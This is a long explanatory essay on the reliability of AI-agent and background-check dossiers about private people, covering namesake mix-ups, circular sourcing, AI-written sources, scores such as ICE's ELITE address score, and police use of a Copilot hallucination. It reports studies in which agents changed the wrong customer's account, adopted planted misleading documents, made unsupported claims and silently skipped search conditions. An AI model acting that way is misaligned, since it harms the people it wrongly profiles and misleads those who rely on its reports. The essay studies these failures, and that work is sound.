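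Top Class Actions (2026) reported in January that Natasha Davis had sued Checkr, a background-check company, in a federal court in Florida. She alleges that Checkr gave a potential employer criminal records that weren't hers, and that it knowingly keeps weak procedures because reports with more information are more profitable. If she is right, Checkr deliberately set a low threshold for matching records to people. These are her allegations, not a court's findings.

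The government sued RentGrow, which screens tenants for landlords, in July after a referral from the Federal Trade Commission. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) mainly alleges that RentGrow often listed one conviction or eviction several times, making applicants' records look longer than they were. One of its examples also involves identity. RentGrow reported 15 criminal charges against an applicant and found that the person didn't meet the landlord's criteria. After the applicant replied that none of the records were theirs, all 15 charges came off the report and the rejection became an acceptance.

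According to the complaint, when an application lacked a middle name or old addresses, RentGrow got them from a LexisNexis database and passed them to the vendors that searched for criminal and eviction records. In some cases this data was the crucial link between a person and a record, but RentGrow allegedly didn't tell people who asked for their files that it had used the database. When someone disputed a record, RentGrow used the same data to check the match, so if the database had given an applicant a stranger's middle name, the check could confirm the mistake. A person who saw only the court record in their file couldn't trace the error back to the database.

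The TransUnion, RentGrow and Davis cases show what happens when a company has better identifiers and doesn't use them, and a company using an AI agent can do the same. They don't show how often language models pick the wrong person, because TransUnion used conventional name-matching software, and neither the government's complaint against RentGrow nor the report on Davis's suit mentions AI.

### AI systems and people who share a name

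In December 2025 a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after seeing Google's AI-written summary of search results about him. The Canadian Press (2025) reported MacIsaac's account that the summary falsely described him as convicted of sexual assault and internet luring and listed on the national sex offender registry. He said he later learned that the content came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. The First Nation apologised publicly and, by his account, so did Google.

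MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026. Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google* quotes the suit's description of the company's response as "cavalier and indifferent". He ended the case on 29 July without giving a reason, according to *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026). No court ruled on his claims, so the case set no precedent on who is liable for this kind of mix-up.

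*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle shared names. The researchers gave agents tasks such as cancelling the flight reservation for a woman named Sophia Silva. In some runs two reservations matched the name, so the right response was to ask which one the user meant. The researchers varied what the search tool showed and counted how often the agent went ahead without asking. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6.

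| What exists, and what the search shows | Earlier agents went ahead | Newest models went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation, shown | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two, only the first shown | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two, only the first shown, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two, only the first shown, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two, both shown | 20% | 0% |

The newest models are much more careful, but only when something in the search results points to a second person. Better models can't solve this alone, because if a search returns the same result whether one person or two fit the name, the agent has no basis for behaving differently. Zhao and colleagues also examined the code of 418 search tools. Of the general-purpose ones that limit how many results they return, about two in five gave no sign that more existed. Nearly all of those returned at least ten results, which is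 enough to show two people who share a name, but not 50 people named Anna Weber.

The wording of the user's request can also affect whether an agent goes ahead. When the search showed one reservation and a count of two, the earlier agents that reliably acted on a single record went ahead 65% of the time. Adding the sentence "There is only one" to the request raised that to 78%, even though the count contradicted it. An employer who tells an agent there is only one Anna Weber in the industry could make it less careful in the same way.

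Zhao and colleagues then added customers to a simulated shop who had the same names and postcodes as existing customers. When the search tool returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without questioning whose it was. Two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. Returning both customers reduced these mistakes, but the agents often revealed one customer's data to the other. Agents could not change the wrong account when the tool withheld both accounts until the user gave a street address that matched one of them. They then completed 66.5% of the tasks, about the same as when only one customer had the name. The experiment assumed that the user knew the address and told the truth.

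In longer searches, agents tend to keep searching when they should ask the user for clarification. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, wrote 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that take several steps to answer and are unclear at one or more of them. In 38% of the unclear steps, several people or things fitted the description. The agent could ask a simulated user for a clue at any point. When not told that a question might be unclear, the best of 11 models answered 43% correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 got 57% of the individual steps right but 40% of the final answers, partly because a mistake at one step can make the later steps wrong.

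When the models asked a question, it was usually a good one, so the main difficulty was noticing that they needed to ask. Reminding ten models to watch for ambiguity raised their average score from 29% to 34%. Models that kept searching often did worse than those that guessed. Companies have released stronger models since, and few of the questions resembled a background check, so the percentages are weak evidence about dossiers. But an agent researching Anna Weber also has to choose between searching again and asking the employer, who probably has her birth date on file.

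A system can also require the person's identity to be settled before it starts. *mimeo* runs one search and has a model decide whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user picks the right person, or the program stops if there is no user to ask. This should work for well-known experts, but a search for a private person might return only a famous namesake, making the name seem unambiguous.

Asking a second model is a weaker safeguard. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) gave two Claude models pairs of transport researchers who shared a surname, a first initial and at least two coauthors. Both models were highly confident that each of seven pairs was a single person. They were wrong about one pair, Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, who have different given names but had worked with the same people. Both models had relied on the same misleading clue, so the second opinion added little.

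For the fine, the agent should compare any birth date in the notice with the one the employer holds. If the notice gives only a name, somebody could ask the regulator or the candidate. Until then, it is better to leave the claim out than to print it as a "possible match", which is much the same caveat that TransUnion's alerts carried. At 2%, the claim falls far below any reasonable threshold.

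## Whether the sources are reliable and independent of each other

Suppose the employer opens the two articles behind the dossier's third claim and confirms that both are about the right Anna Weber and report that she left Norvik under investigation. Whether to believe them depends on how much the employer can trust each outlet and whether the second did any reporting of its own.

### Rating a source and what it reports

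Intelligence analysts in NATO countries use the Admiralty scale to grade each report with a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its information.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
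| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Impossible to judge | 6 | Impossible to judge |

Analysts give the source a letter and the item a number. They judge the two separately so that a source's good reputation doesn't make a doubtful item look sound, and any letter can go with any number. The letter reflects the source's competence and track record. The number reflects whether other sources confirm the item, whether it makes sense and whether it fits what else the analyst knows. A website the analyst has never seen before gets an F, which means only that the analyst has no basis for judging it and isn't a worse grade than E.

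A court's own record of a judgment deserves an A for what the court decided. Strictly, the item can't get a 1 until another source confirms it, but nobody else is likely to know better than the court what it decided, which suggests that the scale suits informants better than official records. A record of a charge needs more care. It is excellent evidence that prosecutors charged somebody but much weaker evidence that the person committed the crime, so the two claims should get different numbers even though the letter is the same.

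Many records that appear to come from a court come from another source. The National Consumer Law Center's *Broken Records* (2012) describes a lawsuit by a New York woman against the screening company ADP. She said she lost a job offer because ADP reported a pending arrest months after the court had sealed it. ADP appears to have checked the record with the state's Office of Court Administration rather than the county court. Kentucky's equivalent office states in bold type that its reports are not official court records, yet a court held that another screening company could rely on one.

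A gossip site with a history of false stories gets an E. If it reports that a regulator fined Weber, and the regulator's notice confirms the fine, the story is graded E1 and the dossier should cite the notice. If nothing confirms the story, the agent can treat it as a reason to search further but shouldn't include it as a claim.

Data brokers are the hardest to grade, because they resell records that other people made. A broker may correctly report that a court entered a judgment but be years out of date on whether it still stands. The National Consumer Law Center describes a contract under which LexisNexis had to supply Equifax with civil judgments from Virginia, but had to collect the outcomes of those judgments only if it found doing so "commercially reasonable". According to a class action complaint, it never did. When LexisNexis received a large batch of outcomes, Equifax refused to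 buy them because they cost more than it had budgeted. In North Carolina, officials said some companies paid $5,105 for the state's database but refused to pay another $370 a month for daily updates. The state revoked eight companies' licences for spreading bad information or failing to download updates.

These cases are old, but they show why one letter grade per source isn't enough. A broker like that might deserve a B for reporting whether a judgment exists and a D for reporting whether it is still in force. Reporting an outdated record as current can keep someone from getting housing. Nelson gives the case of Helen Stokes, whose application to a senior housing facility failed after a screening company reported two old arrests that had been off the public record for more than six months.

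### Several reports from one origin

The top number on the Admiralty scale requires independent confirmation, and a list of links doesn't show whether the sources are independent. In circular reporting, a claim seems to come from several sources but actually comes from one. In 2007, for example, Wikipedia and the British newspaper *The Independent* both carried the false claim that the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen had worked at Goldman Sachs. An agent checking his career could have cited one to confirm the other.

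Such errors often spread through Wikipedia. Someone adds an unsourced claim, a journalist repeats it, and an editor cites the journalist's article as the source. In 2011, the BBC repeated Wikipedia's wrong release year for a Casio watch, and the BBC's reputation made the mistake hard to remove, even though primary sources gave the right year. A grade of B for the BBC would be fair in general but misleading for that item.

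Separate ownership doesn't make two outlets independent either. Two newspapers with different owners may both have relied on the same former colleague of Weber's.

A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that, before reading the articles, the employer puts the chance that Weber left under investigation at 10%, and that each outlet is four times as likely to publish the story if it is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, each independent report multiplies the odds by four. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, so two independent reports give

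1/9 × 4 × 4 = 16/9, which is a probability of 16/25 = 64%.

If the second outlet simply copies whatever the first one publishes, its article would have appeared whether or not the story was true. Only the first report counts:

1/9 × 4 = 4/9, which is a probability of 4/13 ≈ 31%.

Ten more copies would leave the probability that the story is true at 31%, whereas two independent reports would put it above 50%.

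Partial copying weakens the evidence nearly as much as full copying. Suppose each outlet, working alone, would publish 40% of the time if the story were true and 10% of the time if it were false, but half the time the second outlet just copies the first. Once the first article is out, the chance of a second is 70% if the story is true and 55% if it is false. The second article then multiplies the odds by only about 1.3, raising the probability that the story is true from 31% to 36%.

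The 10% and the factor of four are invented, and an employer will seldom know either. But the factor depends on how reliable the source is. A gossip site that prints any rumour about a local executive is about as likely to publish a false story as a true one, so its report hardly changes the odds, even if it copied nobody. A letter from the regulator might be 100 times as likely to exist if the story is true as if it is false. That letter alone would raise the 10% to 92%, while three independent newspaper reports would raise it to 88%. The employer should therefore look for the letter before looking for a third article.

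Similar wording and close publication dates suggest copying, but shared mistakes are better evidence. Two reporters who investigated separately could both write that Weber left in 2019, because it is true. They are unlikely to both misspell Norvik as "Norwik" unless one copied the other or both copied somebody else. Articles also often name their sources, so an agent can trace a claim back through them. If two articles both quote "a person familiar with the matter", the agent can't trace the claim any further or tell whether they quote the same person.

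### One arrest listed several times

Background-check companies can also count one event as several. The National Consumer Law Center's *Fertile Ground for FCRA Claims*, a lawyers' guide to US law on consumer reports, gives the example of a report that lists the same arrest more than once, leading the company's software to recommend rejecting the applicant. The guide doesn't name a case, but the centre's 2012 report includes several cases of the duplication itself.

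Bahir Smith, a truck driver in Philadelphia, had one arrest on his record. According to his complaint, a screening company listed it three times in a nine-page report in March 2009, and four times in another report nearly a year later. A landlord or employer who rejected anyone with three or more arrests would have rejected him based on either report, even though he had only one.

Software can have trouble recognising the duplicates. The same company listed one case three times in a Chicago man's report, apparently because it had searched on three dates and kept every result, and each entry looked slightly different. In another report, which covered two cases in 28 pages, ADP listed ten charges twice, once from a court's database and once from the state's case management system.

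A person who read those entries side by side would probably notice the repeats, but many decision-makers never see them. TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024) found that almost two-thirds of landlords surveyed received reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation, and that landlords often relied more on the score than on the records behind it.

Removing duplicates is an ordinary task for a screening company. Checkr, for example, says that if a case moves from one court to another, its report includes only the information from the second court. The Maryland bill that Nelson supported would have required regulations for excluding duplicates. But if the government's July 2026 allegations against RentGrow are right, the problem has persisted.

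### AI-written pages as sources

Until recently, a person had to spend time rewriting an article, and the copy often kept phrases from the original. A language model can rewrite the two articles about Weber in seconds without reusing any of their wording. An agent that later finds the result may mistake it for a third source.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, measured how often AI search engines cite AI-written pages. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran an AI-text detector on 19,154 of the cited pages. The detector classified about 16% as AI-written, ranging from 7.3% of ChatGPT's citations to 27.8% of Copilot's.

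The true share may be higher, because the detector flagged none of 200 texts written by people but missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. Readers can't rely on labels either, since the researchers checked 200 of the flagged pages and found no disclosure of AI authorship on any of them.

An AI-written page isn't necessarily wrong, and none of the questions were background checks. But an agent researching a private person probably has to rely on obscure websites more than one researching climate policy does, and about 97% of the AI-written pages came from outside the 25 most-cited websites. Earlier research cited by Allaham and Diakopoulos found that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than sites carrying misinformation do, so an agent may be able to open the rewritten article but not the original.

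AI-written pages can also feed a model's own answers back to it. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated this with 1,019 questions and models from three companies. They had a model answer a question from web pages and expand one or more of its answers into articles. They then added these articles to the sources, or replaced the original pages with them, and asked the question again. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. This didn't happen when they left the model's own articles out.

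When one question asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, GPT-5.2 at first named xQc in half its answers. After five rounds it named xQc in all of them and had dropped another streamer it had often named before. Druck and Smith found that models cited their own articles more than the original pages, even after allowing for differences in quality.

The questions had no single right answer, and the simulated web had no new articles by people, so these rates don't carry over to dossiers. The question of why Weber left Norvik has a factual answer, but a model that lacks the facts may guess. If that guess is published on a web page, the next dossier can cite it as a finding.

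### Misleading documents that agents believed

A source can also be false from the start. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave research agents 100 general research tasks and measured how often their reports endorsed, rather than just mentioned, a particular false conclusion. They tested two open agent systems, each with three models. None of the reports endorsed the conclusion when the search results contained no misleading document, but an average of 54.7% did when the results contained one.

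The 54.7% covers only research in which a misleading document turned up, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary reports are wrong. Nobody knows how often an agent researching a private person would encounter such a document. The models tested were also weaker than the best now available. But Google's commercial research agent, Gemini Deep Research, adopted the conclusion of a single misleading document in 27% of its reports when it received that document directly.

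Further documents made little difference in the open systems, where the rate was 58.3% with five documents. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a simulated web. Agents accepted the false claim 88.1% of the time when one of ten search results was fabricated, and at least 98% of the time when five or more were. A rule against printing an accusation without two independent sources would have caught many of these cases, provided the system could tell when several documents had the same author.

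Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search each classed it as misleading, and three of those models also ran the agents. A model could reject a document when judging it was the whole task, then accept the same document's conclusion in the middle of a long investigation, so the agents' failure wasn't simply an inability to recognise false documents.

This suggests checking the claims separately, and the researchers tried it on one of the two open systems. Without any defence, the agent adopted the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of reports, depending on the model. Telling the agent to verify its evidence lowered the range to 37–57%. The range was 20–58% when a second agent checked the finished report claim by claim, and 15–62% with both defences. The second agent sometimes failed, perhaps because it searched the same collection of sources, which still contained the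 misleading documents. A check on a damaging claim about Weber should use a source the first search didn't supply, such as the regulator's own register.

### What ratings, tracing and duplicate checks can fix

Ratings work best for sources that people have used before. They can keep a known gossip site from being used to support an accusation, or flag a broker's court data as out of date. They are much less useful for unfamiliar sites. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit of search engines, 59% of the cited websites were cited only once, and most such sites would probably get an F. A low rating also helps only if the agent acts on it. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, misleading documents attributed to institutions with little authority still led to the false conclusion in 46.2% of reports.

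Tracing a story to its origin corrects the count of independent sources. In Weber's case, it could bring the probability down from 64% to 31%, but it can't show whether the one remaining outlet was right. An agent may notice a false detail when other pages contradict it, as the agent that Paleka and colleagues tested seems to have done. If a false article is the only page on the subject, the employer would have to ask Norvik, the regulator or Weber herself to find out.

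Duplicates are easiest to detect in court records, because a case number can connect entries that look different. News articles have no such number, so software has to compare their content. If it wrongly merged two outlets' independent reports that the regulator had cleared Weber, the evidence in her favour would look weaker than it is.

Deleting duplicate entries can remove information the remaining ones lack. When three entries cover the same arrest, for example, only one might record that the court dismissed the charge. It is safer to count the arrest once and let the employer open all three entries.

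## Claims no source states: inferences, scores and "nothing found"

The articles about Weber's departure from Norvik at least state what the dossier claims. No source states that she shows signs of financial strain, or that she has never been in a lawsuit. Some dossiers also rate their subjects with a number that a program has calculated. A citation alone can't support any of these claims, and what the employer needs instead depends on the kind of claim:

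- An inference is a conclusion that the system draws from several facts. The employer needs the reasoning and a source for each fact.
- A score is a number that stands for a judgement, such as how risky a tenant is. The employer needs to know what the number measures, what data went into it, and how often similar scores have turned out to be right.
- A claim of absence reports that a search found nothing. The employer needs to know what the search covered and how much such a search usually misses.

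### Inferences and their premises

The claim about financial strain may rest on a house sale, a late filing and a move to a cheaper district. Suppose it needs three premises: the house was Weber's, she was responsible for the late filing, and the new address is hers. If each is 90% likely and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. An employer who checks them one at a time and finds each fairly safe could easily overlook the roughly 27% chance that at least one is false.

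Premises about one person are often not independent, since a single wrong identity match could make all three false. Even so, if each premise is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is between 70% and 90%, however they are related.

How the reasoning combines the facts matters more. If any two of the three would be enough, the chance that at least two hold is 97%, again assuming independence. A dossier that only lists three facts beside a conclusion doesn't show the employer which case applies.

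Even true premises may not lead to the conclusion. Weber may have sold the house in a divorce, filed late because her accountant was ill, and moved to be near her parents. Suppose that 60% of people for whom all three premises hold are under financial strain, and 10% of everyone else. The probability that Weber is under strain is then

0.729 × 0.6 + 0.271 × 0.1 ≈ 46%.

The result depends as much on the invented 60% and 10% as on the three premises, and no land register or company filing contains those figures. An employer who reads "shows signs of" can't tell that the probability is close to 50%.

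An agent can also invent a premise partway through its work. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for where errors enter an agent's work. They reconstructed the visible steps of six research agents, split those steps into single actions and claims, and had an automated checker examine each one, including claims the agents made before the final report.

Between 10% and 15% of the claims had no support in anything the agent had retrieved. Another 7% to 21% cited a document that didn't support them, although a different retrieved document did. None of the work was a background check, and these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use because the researchers picked 100 questions that were likely to cause errors.

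Fewer than 2% of the agents' planned actions relied on something they had made up earlier. But in the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors came in the first third of the work. An agent might note early on that Weber "had to sell her house", when the land register records only a sale, and then search for debts. A reader of the finished dossier would see the citation to the register but not the note.

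The agents also favoured what they found early and what many passages repeated. Among the most relevant material, they ignored 84% of the small groups of similar passages and 74% of the large ones. This is a particular problem for inferences, because a fact that would undermine one may appear only once. The agents could overlook a single article mentioning Weber's divorce in favour of several pages about her house sale.

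### How US intelligence analysts separate fact from judgement

Intelligence analysts often have to draw conclusions that no source states. After the September 11 attacks and the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, the US Congress required reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty. The resulting rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies.)

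The directive requires analysts to distinguish clearly between the information they hold, their assumptions and their judgements. An assumption is something they suppose to frame or support an argument, and a judgement is a conclusion from the information, the analysis and the assumptions. If an argument depends on an assumption, analysts must state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. They must also assess plausible alternative explanations and, where appropriate, identify findings that would change their judgement.

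For probabilities, they must use one of two sets of terms:

| Chance | One set | The other set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

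Confidence concerns how good the basis for a judgement is, and is separate from likelihood. An analyst can be highly confident that a coin has an even chance of landing heads, or have little confidence in a guess that something is very likely. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, to keep readers from confusing the two.

Under these rules, the claim about Weber might read: "There is a roughly even chance that Weber is under financial strain. Confidence in this judgement is low, because it rests on three public records and assumes that she moved to save money. A divorce would also explain the sale and the move." This version is longer than the original, but it is much less damaging to her and gives the employer something to check.

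Analysts don't always follow the rules. In The Cipher Brief, a security news site, a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework, and calls the probability scale restrictive and cumbersome. A program could easily apply the wording every time. But the wording is only as reliable as the estimate behind it, and a model may write "likely" without having estimated a probability.

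### Whether a dossier should leave inferences out

There is a good case for a simpler rule of printing only what sources state and letting the employer draw the conclusions. Every remaining claim could be checked against its source, and the employer knows more than the agent about what the job requires. A hint of money trouble can also lose somebody a finance job, even if the dossier adds caveats.

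But choosing and ordering facts already implies conclusions. If the dossier drops the sentence about strain but lists the house sale, the late filing and the move on consecutive lines, many employers will infer the strain themselves. The implied version is in some ways worse, because it comes with no probability or alternative explanation, and the vendor can deny having made the claim. A dossier also can't avoid inference completely, since even treating the "Anna Weber" in a land register as the candidate is an inference.

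This objection is right that a list of facts isn't neutral, but that doesn't mean an agent should print every conclusion it can reach. It seems better to ask why each fact is in the dossier. Weber's job history belongs there because the employer asked for it, whatever it suggests. Her house sale is there only because of what it suggests, so the dossier should either state that conclusion with its premises and the alternatives, or leave out both the sale and the conclusion.

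Directive 203 has a rule in favour of each option. It tells analysts to include personal information only where it serves a specific analytic purpose, which would probably exclude the house sale. It also tells them not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. The second rule makes sense for officials who must act on a foreign government's intentions and can't get a straight answer by asking, but an employer can ask Weber. The claim about financial strain has roughly even odds of being true and rests on three weak signs, so the report should leave out both the claim and the three facts behind it.

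### What a score would need

Turning the inference into a number makes it harder to check. Suppose the dossier gives Weber a financial risk score of 72 out of 100. This could mean a 72% chance of some event, a higher risk than 72% of other applicants, or a total of points that somebody assigned to house sales and late filings. An employer who doesn't know which can't work out what would make the score wrong. A lawsuit against the hiring-software company Eightfold and European rulings concern whether subjects may see the information behind their scores, but the employer needs much the same information.

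If the number is a probability, the vendor can test it by collecting many past cases with a score of about 80% and counting how often the event happened. If it happened in about 80% of them, the score is well calibrated at that level. One wrong prediction at 80% proves little, since one in five should be wrong. At 100%, a single error shows that the number isn't a reliable probability.

A score can be well calibrated overall but unreliable for some groups of people. Suppose a score estimates the chance that an address is current, and the addresses it rates at 80% are correct for 90% of settled residents but only 50% of people who move often. If three-quarters of the cases are settled residents, 80% of the addresses are correct overall. The score would pass an overall calibration test but still mislead anyone looking for a person who moves often, such as a seasonal worker.

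### The address score in ELITE

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that carries out deportations, uses an address score of this kind in a tool called ELITE. The tool, made by the data-analysis company Palantir, maps possible deportation targets and brings up a dossier on each. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* reports, from a guide the news site obtained, that officers see a "confidence score" for a person's address, based on data from the health department and other agencies.

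The 2025 *AI Use Case Inventory* from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, describes a more modest tool, in which language models extract addresses from criminal records and warrants and officers review the results. The entry doesn't mention the confidence score. DHS first presumed that ELITE was "high-impact", a category with stricter safeguards, then decided it was not. It reasoned that the output is limited to addresses in a standard format and isn't a "principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on people.

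An ICE officer identified as JB testified under oath about the tool in an Oregon court case. According to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*, he said officers go to denser areas and wouldn't go to a house with one pin and a 10% likelihood that the person lived there. The Daily Beast quotes him: "The app could say 100 percent, and it's wrong." He added that officers still do their own checks.

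JB treats the score as a probability. If he is right, and has really seen wrong addresses scored at 100%, the score is badly calibrated at the top of its range. Directive 203's scale stops at 99%, though the directive excludes purely law-enforcement information and so probably doesn't cover ELITE. But "confidence" may instead refer to how recent the records are or how many agree, in which case 100% would mean something else. An officer reading the score on a phone can't tell which meaning applies.

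Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, found in September that ELITE's precise data sources, accuracy and safeguards for human review were still not public. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, reports that the government never published the privacy assessment the law requires, which might have disclosed some of this information. Five ICE officials told Loftus that the app comes as standard on deportation officers' phones.

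Using the map to pick places adds another inference. Suppose an apartment complex has 40 pins, each with a 10% chance of being right. On average, four of the 40 people live there, and if the pins are independent, the chance that at least one does is over 98%. That makes the complex look promising, but there is still a 90% chance that any particular person on the map doesn't live there. Officers also learn nothing from the scores about residents who aren't on the map.

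A pin also doesn't mean someone is in the country unlawfully. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes testimony that the map showed people with an "immigration nexus", which could include immigrants who came lawfully and later became citizens. In Woodburn, Oregon, officers saw a man get into a van, checked the number plate and concluded that the registered owner was on a target list. They followed the van without confirming who was driving, so even if each record was accurate, they were guessing that the driver was the owner.

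In February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai found that ICE had probably made unlawful warrantless arrests in Oregon, and ordered a halt to the practice while the case continues. His opinion cited testimony that ELITE's leads were, generally speaking, "not accurate". ICE has appealed, according to Public Citizen, an advocacy group whose lawyers are working on the appeal. The ruling concerned whether officers had assessed each person's likelihood of escaping before they could get a warrant, so it doesn't settle how accurate the score is. The testimony is one witness's impression, and measuring an error rate would require comparing a sample of scored addresses with where the people lived.

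### What "nothing found" is worth

The value of "No litigation was found" depends on how common litigation is among people like Weber and how much of it the search would find. Suppose that 10% of such people have been in a lawsuit and the search finds 60% of those who have. Among 1,000 people, 100 have been in one. The search finds 60 of them and misses 40, and it correctly finds nothing on the other 900. The chance that somebody with an empty result has been in a lawsuit is therefore

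40 / (40 + 900) ≈ 4%.

The empty result lowers the chance of a lawsuit from 10% to 4%, which is useful but doesn't rule one out. If 30% of finance directors have been in a lawsuit, the same search leaves a chance of about 15%. If 10% have, but the search finds only a fifth of those cases, the chance is still about 8%, and the employer has learned almost nothing.

An agent can also narrow a search without reporting it. The five agents whose planning Zhan and colleagues could see left 4% to 28% of the conditions in a question unaddressed. If the employer asks for cases in two countries since 2010, including any under a former surname, the agent may skip the former surname and still report that it found nothing.

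Zhan and colleagues also tested whether agents could recognise that a question had no answer. They took questions with short, definite answers and changed a detail, such as a date, in 25 of them so that no answer fitted. They mixed these with 25 answerable questions, ran each question twice, and counted it as correct if either run was right.

| Agent | Correct when an answer existed | Correctly reported no answer | Reported no answer, all 50 questions |
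|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini | 12% | 0% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 28% | 22% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 32% | 42% |
| Qwen | 0% | 72% | 60% |
| Grok | 24% | 8% | 10% |
| Salesforce | 0% | 80% | 80% |

The last two columns show that Salesforce's agent reported no answer for 80% of the impossible questions, the highest rate, and for 80% of all questions. It must therefore have reported no answer for about 80% of the answerable questions too, so its "no answer" gave no information about whether an answer existed. If a litigation search behaved the same way, an empty result would leave the chance that Weber had been in a lawsuit at 10%. Gemini never correctly reported that an answer didn't exist, a fault that in a dossier could mean presenting a stranger's lawsuit as Weber's. These questions were deliberately hard, and newer agents may do better, but an employer shouldn't assume there is nothing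 to find when an agent reports nothing.

Identity matching can also make an uncertain result look empty. The search might return 30 cases involving an Anna Weber, none with a birth date, and the agent might drop them all because it can't tell whose they are. Dropping each case is reasonable, but "No litigation was found" would then hide 30 unresolved records. The dossier should state how many there are without attributing any of them to her.

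A vendor can measure how many lawsuits its search misses by testing it on people whose lawsuits are already known, under the same limits on time and databases. If the search finds 60 of 100 known lawsuits, that supports the 60% in the calculation, at least for people and courts like those in the test. Weber's dossier could then state: "A search of the national court database for 2010 to 2026, under Anna Weber and Anna Weber-Lang, found no case that could be matched to her. It did not cover local courts or courts abroad. In tests, this search found about 60% of known cases."

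## Whether people check the claims before they decide

A dossier can state what a search covered and still mislead an employer who skips that sentence. Every check described so far, from opening a link to comparing birth dates, helps only if someone does it before the decision. In October 2025, several police officers and officials in Birmingham could have checked a dossier on a football club's supporters, but they all missed false claims in it.

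### The match that never took place

Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, was due to host the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. Birmingham City Council was responsible for the match's safety certificate and took advice from a safety advisory group that heard from the police and other bodies. West Midlands Police at first planned for Maccabi's supporters to attend. The force changed its position after speaking to Dutch police by video call on 1 October and reading official Dutch reports on disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam the year before.

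The chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, set out what happened next, and MPs added further details in the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026):

- 7 October: Officers briefed the advisory group orally, and got little wrong.
- 10 October: The group's chair had asked for a clearer rationale. A senior commander replied with a letter that contained false statements about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search.
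- 16 October: Officers gave another oral briefing, which left those statements out. The group advised Aston Villa to give the visitors no tickets.
- 24 October: After public criticism, the group met to consider the matter afresh, using a written police report. The report gave Maccabi's most recent match in Britain as one against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. There was no such match.

The ban stayed in place. One interviewee from the force told the inspectors that the West Ham match came from Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and called it "an AI hallucination".

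The committee had already asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, where the match came from. On 1 December he denied that an AI search had produced it and put it down to "social media scraping". On 6 January he told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. He corrected this in a letter on 12 January, 11 weeks after the report, and has since retired. The committee concluded that he hadn't misled it on purpose, because nobody had told him about Copilot. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the MPs criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out after their first question.

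Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, had influenced what the force told the advisory group and how strongly it put its case. He found no evidence that antisemitism played a part. The committee agreed about the bias and added that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence". It also blamed the advisory group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that the group had to ask for more afterwards.

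The IOPC, the police conduct watchdog for England and Wales, reported in August 2026 that it was investigating five people. It saw an indication that Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member may have committed gross misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC had not yet decided whether any of the five had a case to answer.

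### What the error changed, and what would have caught it

The reference to the West Ham match can't have caused the original ban, because it first appeared eight days later. It could have affected only the review on 24 October, where it was a small part of a long argument. The claims about Amsterdam mattered more. The committee describes the force's view of events there as the "tipping point" for recommending a ban, and some of the AI-sourced claims were in the letter of 10 October, before the decision. Officers didn't repeat them aloud on 16 October, but Cooke thinks they were still in the commanders' minds.

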